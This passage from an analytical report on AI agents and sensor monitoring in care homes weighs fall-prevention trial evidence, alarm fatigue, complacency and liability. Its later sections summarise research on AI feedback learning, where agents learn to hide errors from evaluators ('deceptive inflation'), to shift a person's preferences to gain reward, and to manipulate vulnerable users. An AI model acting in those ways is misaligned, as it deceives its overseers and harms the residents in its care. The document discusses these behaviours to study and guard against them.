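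Staff reported that alerts arrived late or not at all. Handsets froze or ran out of battery, the network dropped out, and people unplugged sensors while cleaning. An agent therefore needs to track separately whether an alert was sent, whether it reached a phone, whether a worker accepted it, and whether that worker reached the resident. If nobody accepts the alert within two minutes, for example, the agent could notify a second worker, then the nurse in charge after five minutes.

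If each phone misses 5% of alerts and the failures are independent, two phones will both miss only one alert in 400. But a network failure disconnects both at once, so the final step should use something that doesn't rely on the network, such as a wired bell. Staff also need a warning when a sensor stops working, or they may take its silence to mean the resident is asleep.

Sending more alerts doesn't help when no care worker is free. If both night workers are lifting someone, a third alert only interrupts them. The agent can tell Mrs Ellis that it has called for help, but it should not promise that someone is on the way.

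### The Dorset trial

The best-known recent British trial of monitoring in care homes took place in Dorset. Dorset Council offered homes up to £10,000 each to install sensors, according to its *Acoustic monitoring in care homes project launched*. Social Care Today's *AI to support care staff at night* (2024) reports that the organisers wanted between nine and 22 homes, but six took part. To qualify, a home needed digital care records, strong Wi-Fi and a power outlet in every bedroom.

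The plan was to install 184 sensors between January and March 2025. Each had a microphone and an infrared motion sensor, and the software spent two weeks learning a resident's usual night-time patterns before it reported changes from them. The Local Government Association describes switching the sensors off during the day as best practice, so the system would not have helped Mrs Ellis at 3:10 pm.

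BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) gives the results, comparing the homes before and after installation:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| All falls | −49.2% |
| Unwitnessed falls in bedrooms | −58.2% |
| Ambulance callouts | −63.7% |
| Transfers to hospital | −79.3% |
| Days in hospital | −72.6% |
| Safeguarding notices | −51.9% |

The percentages cover the whole pilot, and five of the six homes had positive outcomes. Ally Cares, the company that supplied the sensors, says total falls rose in one home. It also says the "before" figures came from the homes' applications to join, the evaluators adjusted for reporting periods of different lengths, and the homes defined and recorded falls differently. Neither account gives the number of falls behind the percentages. The council said in January 2026 that the NHS would soon publish the full report.

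#### What a before-and-after comparison can show

In the trial, six homes installed and ran the system and reported far fewer falls afterwards. The trial had no comparison homes, so it cannot show how many falls would have happened without the sensors.

A home may apply for help just after an unusually bad period. Suppose many homes each average 10 falls a quarter, with the number varying purely by chance, and a scheme recruits those that have just had 14 or more. Those homes will have averaged about 15.4 falls in the bad quarter and will average 10 in the next, a drop of 35%, even if nobody installs anything. The same effect could account for some of the Dorset result, since the baseline came from applications for funding.

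The total number of falls can also drop when a resident who falls every week dies or moves to a nursing home. New equipment brings training and attention from managers, which could prevent falls even if the equipment had no effect.

The real effect could be larger than it looks, because monitoring tends to reveal falls that staff would not have recorded, as the depth cameras in Japan did. Recorded falls should therefore rise if nothing else changes. But this argument works only if homes counted falls the same way throughout.

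Ambulance callouts dropped more than falls did, so there were about 29% fewer callouts per fall. Ally Cares interprets this as a sign that staff reached residents earlier and prevented more serious harm. The drop could also reflect a change in how the ambulance service handled calls, as happened in Cornwall.

### Trials with something to compare

Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* describes seven homes that completed a trial in 2024, each using one of four technologies. The evaluators examined ambulance records for 183 homes from April 2021 to December 2024 and compared the pilot homes with the rest of the county. Falls and ambulance callouts were already declining across the county, and the pilot homes followed the same trend. Had the evaluators looked only at the pilot homes, they would have attributed this decline to the sensors. The ambulance service was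 also resolving more calls by telephone. The council concluded that any direct effect of the sensors was "at best modest".

Trials in only a few homes are too small to rule out a useful effect. Homes with one ceiling-mounted camera system recorded very few falls, but most homes have so few falls in any month that a single period with few falls is weak evidence that the system prevents them.

Stronger evidence comes from hospitals. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 Melbourne wards to reduce or eliminate alarms that sound or page a nurse when a patient leaves a bed or chair. They tested whether falls would rise by more than two per 1,000 bed days, the margin hospital representatives had agreed in advance.

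With fewer alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper confidence limit was just inside the margin. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the researchers could not rule out an important increase. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often. The trial did not find that high alarm use prevented falls, but its margin was generous, since two extra falls per 1,000 bed days would mean 29 more a year in a home with 40 residents. The wards also met their alarm targets only about half to two-thirds of the time, which would make any difference harder to detect.

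The main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCP Council | Six care homes | Same homes before installation | Falls down 49.2% |
| Payne and Kane | 15 residents of care homes | Same residents before installation | Falls down from 58 to 27 |
| Lancaster University | 79 care homes | Before the lamps; no comparison homes mentioned | Falls down 32% |
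| Cornwall Council | Seven care homes | Other homes in the county | At best a modest effect |
| Pu and colleagues | 18 hospital wards | Higher alarm use | No clear difference in falls |

The large improvements come from studies without a comparison group, so a home should not expect to halve its falls by buying the sensors. The sensors in those studies may still have worked, since the devices differed and hospital patients differ from care-home residents.

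Payne and Kane found a statistically significant reduction in falls and wrote that it had therefore not occurred by chance, though they accepted that the device might not be the only cause. A significance test cannot separate the device's effect from the effects of other changes. The homes had chosen residents they considered at high risk of falling. If some of them had just had an unusually bad spell, their falls would probably have declined anyway, though four of the 15 had not fallen in the three months before. When staff gave a reason for an alert, they recorded slightly more cases in which the resident had already left the bed (286) than in which she was about to (261), so the warning often came too late.

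The Lancaster evaluation was much larger and independent of the manufacturer, but the scheme gave priority to the homes at greatest risk. Average response times after a fall dropped from 11 minutes to about three. Lamps that detect falls at once could plausibly have caused this drop, but before they were installed, staff could often only estimate when an unseen fall had happened.

Promotional figures deserve more caution. The Care Home Environment's *Award-winning North London project sees falls cut by 87 per cent* covers ten homes using the Ally system, but the article's text says "up to" 87% and reports a 56% reduction in falls for one home. A British government announcement, *4D tech to prevent falls to be rolled out*, credits pilots of another commercial product with 66% fewer falls and about 97.5% fewer ambulances, but doesn't describe how these reductions were measured.

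Support for staff may matter as much as the device, and a home that buys only the sensors may get much less from them. At a retirement community in Missouri, residents with sensors stayed 1.7 years longer than those without, according to a summary in *Effects of a mobility monitoring system on the cost of care*. Nurses there may have caught illnesses earlier, or the residents with sensors may have been healthier to begin with. *Translating Research to Practice* (Lane, Rantz and Skubic, 2019) describes the use of similar sensor alerts in six assisted-living facilities, where the team had to repeat the training, telephone staff to explain alerts, and hold them accountable for responding.

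### Too many false alarms

In a South Australian trial, a monitoring system sent more alerts than staff could answer. SA Health, the state health department, ran the trial from March 2021 to March 2022, using cameras and microphones at an aged-care service and a residential mental health service. The software was designed to detect falls, calls for help, screams and people needing assistance. It often reported a fall when a care worker crouched to help a resident move.

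iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* summarises the evaluation by the consultancy PwC. The organisers had expected 10 false alerts a day and got about three times as many. If each took five minutes to check (an illustrative figure), they would have used up nearly three hours of staff time a day. In the final months, staff could no longer answer every alert, and on at least one occasion they did not respond to a resident who really had fallen.

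PwC judged the system "not yet sufficiently accurate" for residential aged care, InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports. Calibration had taken four months and shortened the active trial. The government put the cost at A$839,564 and said the system was no longer in operation, according to Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022). Most residents were unconcerned by the false alerts, and some found the extra attention comforting.

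Staff may ignore alerts because they lack time or no longer trust them. More staff would help with the first problem, but distrust can last even after the software improves. In Cornwall, televisions and radios set off some systems, and staff trusted the systems less because of false alerts and missed detections. A home should therefore test a system in a few rooms before connecting 40 rooms to the same two phones.

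### Too much trust

Staff can also rely on a system so much that they stop watching for residents' needs themselves, which researchers call automation complacency. This is harder to study than alarm fatigue because a need that neither the sensor nor a person notices leaves no record.

Staff turn residents who cannot move well, often every two hours, to prevent pressure sores. In the County Durham evaluation, bed sensors measured how often 15 such residents moved by themselves. Based on these measurements, the residents needed 4,700 turns instead of the 7,011 expected from their care protocols. A third fewer turns would mean better sleep for residents and less lifting for staff.

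But for some residents who stayed in bed all the time, the sensors gave no turn alerts for days at a stretch. One resident was monitored for 59 days and had alerts on only 15. Payne and Kane could not explain the gaps, but suggested an unsuitable turning protocol, a limitation of the technology and hospital admission as possible causes. The figures for another resident are inconsistent, showing two turns needed in total but alerts on 83 days. Staff did not receive these alerts and continued turning residents as usual. If they had relied on the sensors, a resident who could not move might have lain in one position for days.

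In the Melbourne trial, staff on wards that reduced their alarms more often placed patients where people outside the room could see them. This hints indirectly that staff may have watched less closely when they could rely on an alarm. But on wards that eliminated alarms, patients were less likely to have a call bell within reach, so removing alarms did not improve every other precaution.

Fixing one of these failures can cause the other. If a supplier makes the software less sensitive to reduce false alarms, staff get fewer alerts, and those they get are usually correct. Staff may then start to assume that no alert means no one needs help, even though the system now misses more needs.

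### Fewer checks at night

Two-thirds of the Dorset homes reduced their scheduled night checks, and half reported that residents slept better. Opening a door and switching on a light every hour can wake someone who needed nothing, and poor sleep can leave a person with dementia more confused the next day.

A resident may be cold, wet, thirsty or lying awake in pain without making a sound, and a care worker at the door can notice this when a microphone and a motion sensor cannot. Residents with the most advanced dementia are often the least likely to call out, and the Maryland study showed how much discomfort goes unnoticed when an assessment relies on speech.

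If staff check every two hours, a silent need that begins at a random moment goes unnoticed for an hour on average, compared with three hours if they check every six. These intervals are illustrative, but they show how much longer a need can go unnoticed when a home replaces checks with a sensor that cannot detect it.

Homes can make this decision separately for each resident. Someone who sleeps lightly and can use a call button may be better off with no routine checks, while Mrs Ellis may need a quiet look at midnight and again before dawn. Before cutting her checks, the home could run the sensor alongside them for a few weeks and count how often a worker finds a need that produced no alert. It should also make sure staff know when her sensor is off. Residents in Dorset could withdraw their consent by turning the sensor off, but staff who no longer visit might assume that a resident is asleep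 because there are no alerts.

### What care workers expect

Monitoring also changes staff's work. For *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) held two workshops with 24 care workers in the United States in September and November 2024. Eighteen were personal health aides, who work in people's own homes, and six were nursing assistants, who work in places such as nursing homes. The workers discussed an imagined system of sensors, a voice assistant and an app for carers.

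In a video shown at the workshops, the system predicts that a Mr Jones may fall, advises him to sit and alerts his caregiver, Maria, while she is doing the laundry. Maria then has to persuade him to do a balance exercise, so the prediction gives her an extra task.

Participants expected other extra work, including learning the system and reassuring people who distrusted it. One nursing assistant remembered an earlier technology that required answers to 50 questions about each patient. If residents with dementia could not give the system feedback, staff might have to enter it for them.

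Participants disagreed about cameras. Some aides wanted footage to prove that clients had hit or racially abused them, because families did not always believe the aides. Others feared that relatives or agencies would judge a clip without knowing what had happened before it. One aide designed a button for logging her work alongside the footage, and another wanted a sign that lit up when the family was watching. The fear of being misjudged is realistic, since the South Australian system mistook the ordinary movements of staff for incidents.

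Sensors without cameras can expose workers too. Several aides were not allowed to use the bathroom in clients' homes but sometimes did, and they worried that an intelligent toilet would reveal it. Some participants nevertheless wanted more accountability. One proposed sending reminders to caregivers who neglected their duties and telling the family only later.

Many aides feared that the technology would cut their hours or replace them. The nursing assistants were less worried because their patients needed hands-on care, and they doubted that a facility with staff watching day and night needed such a system. But two night workers in a home with 40 residents can hardly watch everyone constantly.

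All 18 aides were Pacific Islanders, and nobody at the workshops used a working system. The study is therefore good evidence of what these workers feared and wanted, but not of how often such problems occur. In England, RAND evaluated sensors in people's own homes and found real but uneven benefits, as well as privacy concerns and cases where sensors made anxiety worse.

### Who answers for a wrong inference

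One aide in the workshops had pressed a button on a heated toilet she did not know how to operate. The toilet burned her client, and she took the blame. An eldercare agent could put staff in the same position many times a day.

Suppose the agent sends "Mrs Ellis is probably bored". A care worker turns on the radio and leaves, and at bedtime a nurse finds that Mrs Ellis has a fractured hip. The worker acted on the message, but she might have been expected to ask about pain. The home may have told her to clear every alert within two minutes. The supplier designed a message that left out a 26% probability of pain. All three contributed to the harm, but the worker is the easiest to identify because she was in the room.

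A worker might dismiss a "possible pain" message because she thinks Mrs Ellis is looking for her daughter. Nobody will review that decision if she is right, but if she is wrong, the record will show exactly when she rejected a correct warning. Overriding a wrong inference can also end badly, because the worker's own guess may be wrong too. For example, the agent may suggest hunger and the worker may assume boredom when the real problem is pain.

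This gives workers a reason to follow the agent even when they doubt it, because they can defend a mistake by pointing to the screen. Managers who want staff to use their own judgement have to protect a worker who overrides an alert for a sensible reason, even if she turns out to be wrong. Managers should also worry if nobody ever overrides the agent.

Green and colleagues argue that a caregiver who is told about a change in someone's condition should not be responsible for working out what the change means clinically. The system should make clear what she should do and when to pass the matter on. A care worker might have to visit Mrs Ellis, ask her about pain and tell a nurse if she winces. The nurse would then decide what the wince means.

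In England, an employer is generally liable for negligence by its staff in the course of their work. A care home also has its own duties to provide safe care, which it cannot meet by buying software. If the home cut night checks, ignored known network failures or left one worker with more alerts than she could answer, the mistake began with how the home was run.

Suppliers are harder to hold responsible. A contract may say the software only supports staff decisions, even when staff have no time to make their own. British law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is unsettled how far this covers standalone software. Revised EU rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly count software as a product. Under either system, an injured resident would have to show that a defect caused the harm, which is difficult if several people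 also had a chance to notice the problem.

The outcome may depend on who holds the records. To reconstruct the afternoon, an investigator would need the sensor readings, the probabilities the agent calculated, the exact message, the time it reached the phone and the number of staff on duty. The supplier may hold most of these records, and it has an interest in the outcome. A home should therefore secure access to them in its contract with the supplier.

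## Learning from residents' reactions and how errors build up

After the agent plays Mrs Ellis a song, it can note what she does next and adjust its estimate of how well music works for her. The simplest method is a running average:

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) / n

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried music, and the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If music worked in 11 of the first 19 attempts and works again on the 20th, the estimate rises from 58% to 60%.

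The agent has to suggest a walk occasionally, even while music has the higher average, to find out whether a walk would work better. Otherwise, after a single failed walk on a wet day, it might never suggest one again. A home can allow this kind of experiment with activities staff have approved, but it should not let the agent delay a pain check to see what happens.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. Doctor and colleagues used overrides as feedback for software that controlled the lights, blinds and heating in a test bedroom. The software changed its rules whenever the occupant overrode it. By the end of the first day the occupant no longer needed to, which the researchers took as a sign that the rules had become stable. Mrs Ellis might never override anything because she doesn't know she can, and the software would treat that as approval too.

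### When quiet counts as success

A pressure pad can register that Mrs Ellis has stayed in her chair, so a developer might define success as "sits quietly for ten minutes". Suppose music quiets her 60% of the time when she is bored and 40% of the time when she is in pain, perhaps by distracting her for a while. (All the numbers about her in this section are illustrative.) A quiet spell then favours boredom over pain by only 1.5 to 1, so if the two were equally likely before the music, boredom is now 60% likely and pain 40%. An agent that logs every quiet spell as "boredom relieved" treats this weak evidence as conclusive.

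The mistake then affects later estimates. Suppose Mrs Ellis has 100 restless spells, half caused by boredom and half by pain, and the agent tries music first each time. She goes quiet in 30 of the boredom spells and 20 of the pain spells, and the agent logs all 50 as boredom. A care worker visits her in the other 50 and correctly identifies 20 cases of boredom and 30 of pain. The record now contains 70 cases of boredom and 30 of pain. If the agent uses it to set its prior, it will start the next afternoon with a 70% probability that she is bored. A visit will then seem less necessary, and with fewer visits, care workers will have fewer chances to discover pain.

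More data won't correct this, because 1,000 spells would produce the same split. An agent that applied Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of boredom by 1.5 after each quiet spell and divide them by 1.5 after each restless one. If boredom and pain were the only possibilities and the cause stayed the same from day to day, the agent would need four more quiet spells than restless ones before music had a lower expected loss than a visit, based on the earlier loss table.

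Some restless spells also end by themselves. Mrs Ellis settled after music in half of the 100 spells, but if she would have settled within ten minutes in 45 of the 100 anyway, the music made a difference in only about one spell in 20.

Quiet can even be a bad sign, because the resident may be exhausted, drowsy from a new medicine, or no longer trying to get anyone's attention. Apathy, a loss of interest and motivation, is common in dementia, and a movement sensor cannot distinguish it from contentment. Practitioners surveyed during the COVID-19 restrictions often saw calmer behaviour and more apathy together. In the Maryland nursing homes, even people who watched residents missed pain. Neither study shows how often a quiet resident is in pain, which is the figure the agent would need.

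A stricter definition of success would help. It could require that Mrs Ellis stays settled after the music stops, eats her next meal and shows no sign of pain when she stands up, since pain is easier to see when people move.

### Feedback from someone who sees only part of the situation

A care worker could rate each intervention instead, but she may see little more than the sensor does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models in which people judge the software's behaviour and the software learns to produce what they prefer. In their model, the evaluator sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and gives feedback accordingly:

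perceived value = sum over possible situations of P(situation | what she sees) × value of that situation

The software learns to maximise this perceived value, which can differ from the real value. In one example, an assistant installs programs on a user's computer and can hide error messages. When it hides them, the user assumes that all is probably well, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

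Something similar could happen in the lounge. Suppose we score a comfortable resident 1 and a resident in pain 0. Music always quiets Mrs Ellis but leaves her comfortable only 60% of the time. A care worker who glances in thinks a quiet resident is 90% likely to be comfortable, so she rates the music 0.90. A full pain check, which the care worker sees from start to finish, leaves Mrs Ellis comfortable 85% of the time and gets an average rating of 0.85. An agent trained on these ratings will choose music, although the pain check is much more likely to leave her comfortable.

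Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's behaviour makes people overestimate the results more than they would under the best policy, and it gets better ratings. The software doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues also describe overjustification, in which the agent makes its good work more visible but makes the actual results worse. For example, it might send staff a picture every time a resident settles, using up time that other residents need. They prove that if the same situation always looks the same to the evaluator, a policy that is optimal according to the feedback but not in reality must show at least one of these faults.

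Knowing what the care worker believes doesn't fully solve the problem. If she can never tell a quiet, comfortable resident from a quiet resident in pain, her rating of 0.90 is consistent with valuing comfort at 1 and silent pain at 0, but also with valuing them at 0.95 and 0.45. Software can't learn how bad she considers silent pain from any number of such ratings. The researchers ran four toy experiments with a simulated evaluator. Standard training failed in all four. Software that took the evaluator's limited view into account found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

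#### Later proposals

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback according to what the evaluator believed had happened. It cites an early experiment in which people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong movement. Software that knew what they believed could have learned that they wanted a real grasp. Similarly, an agent could learn from a good rating that the care worker's goal is Mrs Ellis's comfort rather than music. The proposal is theoretical and needs a model of what each worker believes. A home could start by having workers record what they saw separately from what they concluded.

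Waiting for the outcome before collecting feedback is simpler. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with 200 people who shopped online with advice from a chatbot. One version of the chatbot had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. In both cases, a language model played the customer during training. The human shoppers then rated the advice out of five, before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements:

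| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings barely showed the difference. A home could apply the idea by having a nurse rate the afternoon's music after examining Mrs Ellis at bedtime. But the outcome is harder to establish than in the experiment, where Liang and colleagues could simply tell shoppers whether a television had the right resolution.

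The agent can also ask before it acts. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that in ambiguous situations, an agent that never asks first will keep making errors at a steady rate. If the agent asks k questions, each with m equally informative answers, the chance of an error is at most 1/mᵏ. Two questions with four answers each would leave at most about six errors in 100 ambiguous situations. But the proof assumes that answers are informative and preferences stay fixed, and Mrs Ellis may say yes to everything or want something different next month.

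### When an agent changes what a person wants

The agent itself may be the reason her preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary decision process, a single reward function scores every action. Here the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the agent's actions can alter. An agent that maximises satisfaction from moment to moment has this objective:

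total reward = sum over times t of the reward for the action at t, as judged by the person in state θ at t

The agent can increase the total by giving people what they want, or by changing them so that they are easier to satisfy. Suppose Mrs Ellis rates a morning in the lounge with other residents at 5 and a morning alone with a companion robot at 2. After ten mornings with the robot, she has got used to it and rates it at 8. Over ten mornings, the lounge totals 50 and the robot 20. Over 20 mornings, both total 100. Over 30, the lounge totals 150 and the robot 180, so an agent that plans a month ahead would keep her in her room, though every morning there would be worse by her original standards. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of models, an agent that plans far enough ahead will change the person if doing so leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

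Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable solution, because the agent also misses delayed harm. If it lets Mrs Ellis doze all afternoon, it counts the calm hours but not the sleepless night that follows.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
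|---|---|
| The person as she was when the agent started | The agent resists changes of mind that she has good reason to make |
| The person at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards |
| The person she would have become without the agent | The agent cannot aim to improve on that, for example by reviving an interest in company |
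| Every version of her that could come about, all of whom must find the result at least as good as having no agent | Doing nothing may be the only permitted choice |

The first two rows restate the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser about earlier values and present wishes. A designer using the mathematics has to choose a rule openly, but the mathematics doesn't settle which rule is right. Doing nothing is also a poor default in a care home because it can leave a resident in pain.

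*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a compromise that allows limited influence. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the system and under a reference policy, then caps both the total difference and the change in any single step. Capping each step is not enough on its own, because small daily shifts can add up to a large one over a year. Dementia makes the comparison difficult because Mrs Ellis's preferences would change even without the agent, and nobody can observe how they would have changed.

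Experiments suggest that training on user satisfaction produces manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. In a home with 40 residents, 2% is less than one person, so the average satisfaction score could be excellent while one resident came to harm.

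### A baseline that absorbs decline

An agent that compares Mrs Ellis with her own past has to update that baseline as her habits change. Suppose it does so every day:

new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × today's value

She walks 600 metres a day at first, then 2 metres less each day. The baseline falls too, and the gap between it and her latest distance levels off at 2 / 0.05 = 40 metres. If the agent reports only gaps of more than 100 metres, it will report nothing even after 200 days, when she is down to 200 metres a day. If it compared her latest distance with the original 600 metres instead, it would report the decline after about 50 days.

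Doctor and colleagues designed a partial safeguard. Their system holds long-term changes in a separate "probationary" set of rules, compares these rules with the person's current habits and reports the differences to carers. It then adds the changes to its model of the person's normal behaviour. Carers can therefore notice each change, but if nobody acts on a report, the new habit becomes the standard for later comparisons.

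One person without dementia tested this design by living in the room for five days and simulating a sudden change of habit. In a separate demonstration, the occupant switched off a heater that was normally on at that time, and the corresponding rule changed. These are useful checks that the software works, but a sudden change is much easier to detect than a gradual one.

The researchers' earlier system operated the room's equipment, but they decided that the version for people with dementia should only watch, partly because its own actions could obscure changes in the person's behaviour. An eldercare agent that acts cannot avoid this problem. If it turns on the heater every evening, the record will never show that Mrs Ellis has forgotten how to do it herself. If it plays music whenever her hip makes her restless, her baseline may show her becoming calmer while the hip gets worse.

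### Attachment and deception

A companion robot can also cause a need to go unrecorded. If Mrs Ellis spends an hour stroking a robotic seal and the agent logs the hour as company, it may infer that she needs no visitors.

Robert and Linda Sparrow made an early philosophical case against relying on robots in eldercare in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argued that older people have social and emotional needs that robots can't meet, and that it is unethical to substitute an imitation for real social contact. They also expected that, because of financial pressure, any labour that robots saved would lead to less human contact. In their view, a resident who is happy with a robot because she thinks it loves her is still missing something that matters.

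*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications. Some authors share the worry that robots meet emotional needs only superficially. Others reply that many people would otherwise be isolated, particularly during a pandemic, so a robot gives them companionship they would lack. A robot may also treat residents more consistently than staff do, regardless of race, age or gender. The review describes these arguments without weighing them. Its search ended in March 2023, so it includes little on the newest talking companions.

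The reply about isolation is strong when residents would otherwise be alone, but a home can cause that isolation itself by cutting staff after it buys the robot. The home in Salamanca needed fewer nurses on duty once software organised their work, so the Sparrows' economic worry is realistic. A home can check whether this is happening by comparing how many minutes residents spend with people before and after the robot arrives.

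Deception is a separate issue, because a person can be fond of a machine and still know that it is a machine. Berlinger and colleagues cite a newspaper feature about an 85-year-old woman's relationship with ElliQ, which she called "my robot". ElliQ's code of ethics requires it to be open about being a machine and about what it knows and can do. The code still allows it to use human conversational habits, and the preprint calls the robot "she".

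This honesty protects a user who remembers what she is told. According to Leineweber and colleagues, some authors think the risk of deception is greatest when a robot resembles a person or an animal and the user has dementia. Correcting Mrs Ellis every few minutes might upset her and leave her no better informed. It seems reasonable for staff to let her enjoy the seal as she likes, answer truthfully if she asks whether it is alive, and never tell her that it misses her.

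Attachment can grow with use, so a resident's first impression of an AI companion is a poor guide to later reactions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that an AI system's personality can change users' view of it from a tool to a friend, create demand for more AI companionship and alter their beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Developers usually collect ratings after single interactions, when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. These findings are about AI users in general, and people with dementia may respond differently. A home should still ask residents about a companion again after several months, and plan for what happens if it breaks down or the supplier withdraws it.

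### Checks after deployment

Each of these errors can persist while the agent's own figures improve, so a home needs checks that do not rely on those figures. Researchers have tried parts of several such checks:

| Check | Error it could reveal | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment of a sample of residents | Quiet recorded as relief | Maryland researchers compared informants' answers with separate pain ratings |
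| Periods without the intervention | Credit for spells that end by themselves | The COACH trial alternated two weeks with the system and two weeks without |
| Review after a change in health | Decline absorbed into the baseline | Doctor and colleagues simulated a change of habit with one occupant |
| Comparison across groups of residents | Harm to a few people hidden by the average | Williams and Carroll found such harm with simulated users |
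| Log of overridden actions | Wrong guesses that people corrected | Doctor and colleagues used overrides to adjust rules |

None of these studies tested whether the check makes an eldercare agent safer once it is in use.

For the independent assessment, a nurse who has not seen the agent's conclusion should examine residents soon after the agent logs a success. The sample should also include quiet residents for whom the agent did nothing, because otherwise it will leave out the needs the agent missed. If 40% of quiet spells conceal pain, ten random assessments will almost certainly find at least one case, provided the nurse recognises it. If only 5% do, a 95% chance of finding at least one case requires 59 assessments.

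Periods without music can show what music adds, as long as staff continue their usual checks and pain relief. But small effects take a long time to detect. A home would need roughly 400 spells with music and 400 without to distinguish a success rate of 55% from one of 45% by conventional statistical standards. At one spell a day, that would take Mrs Ellis more than two years, and her dementia would probably progress in that time. The home therefore has to combine results from many residents, which gives a better estimate of whether music works in general than of whether it works for her.

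A nurse should review the resident after a fall, a hospital stay, unexplained weight loss or a new medicine. Until then, the agent should stop learning from quiet spells, because a sedative can make every intervention look successful. The nurse should compare the resident with both the latest baseline and a fixed record from when she moved in, and the home should keep the old record even if the nurse approves a new one.

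The most important comparison is between residents who can report pain and those who can't. The home should base this comparison on independent assessments, because the agent's own success rate may be highest among people who cannot complain. A single home may have only a few residents in a group, so suppliers should combine results from several homes.

The log of overrides should include refusals by residents as well as corrections by staff. Each entry should record what the agent inferred, what the person did instead and what they found. A short log may only mean that staff trust the agent too much. The log must also be separate from the agent's learned rules. In Doctor and colleagues' system, a correction during short-term tuning replaces the old conclusion of a rule, so an investigator could not tell from the rules alone what the agent used to do.
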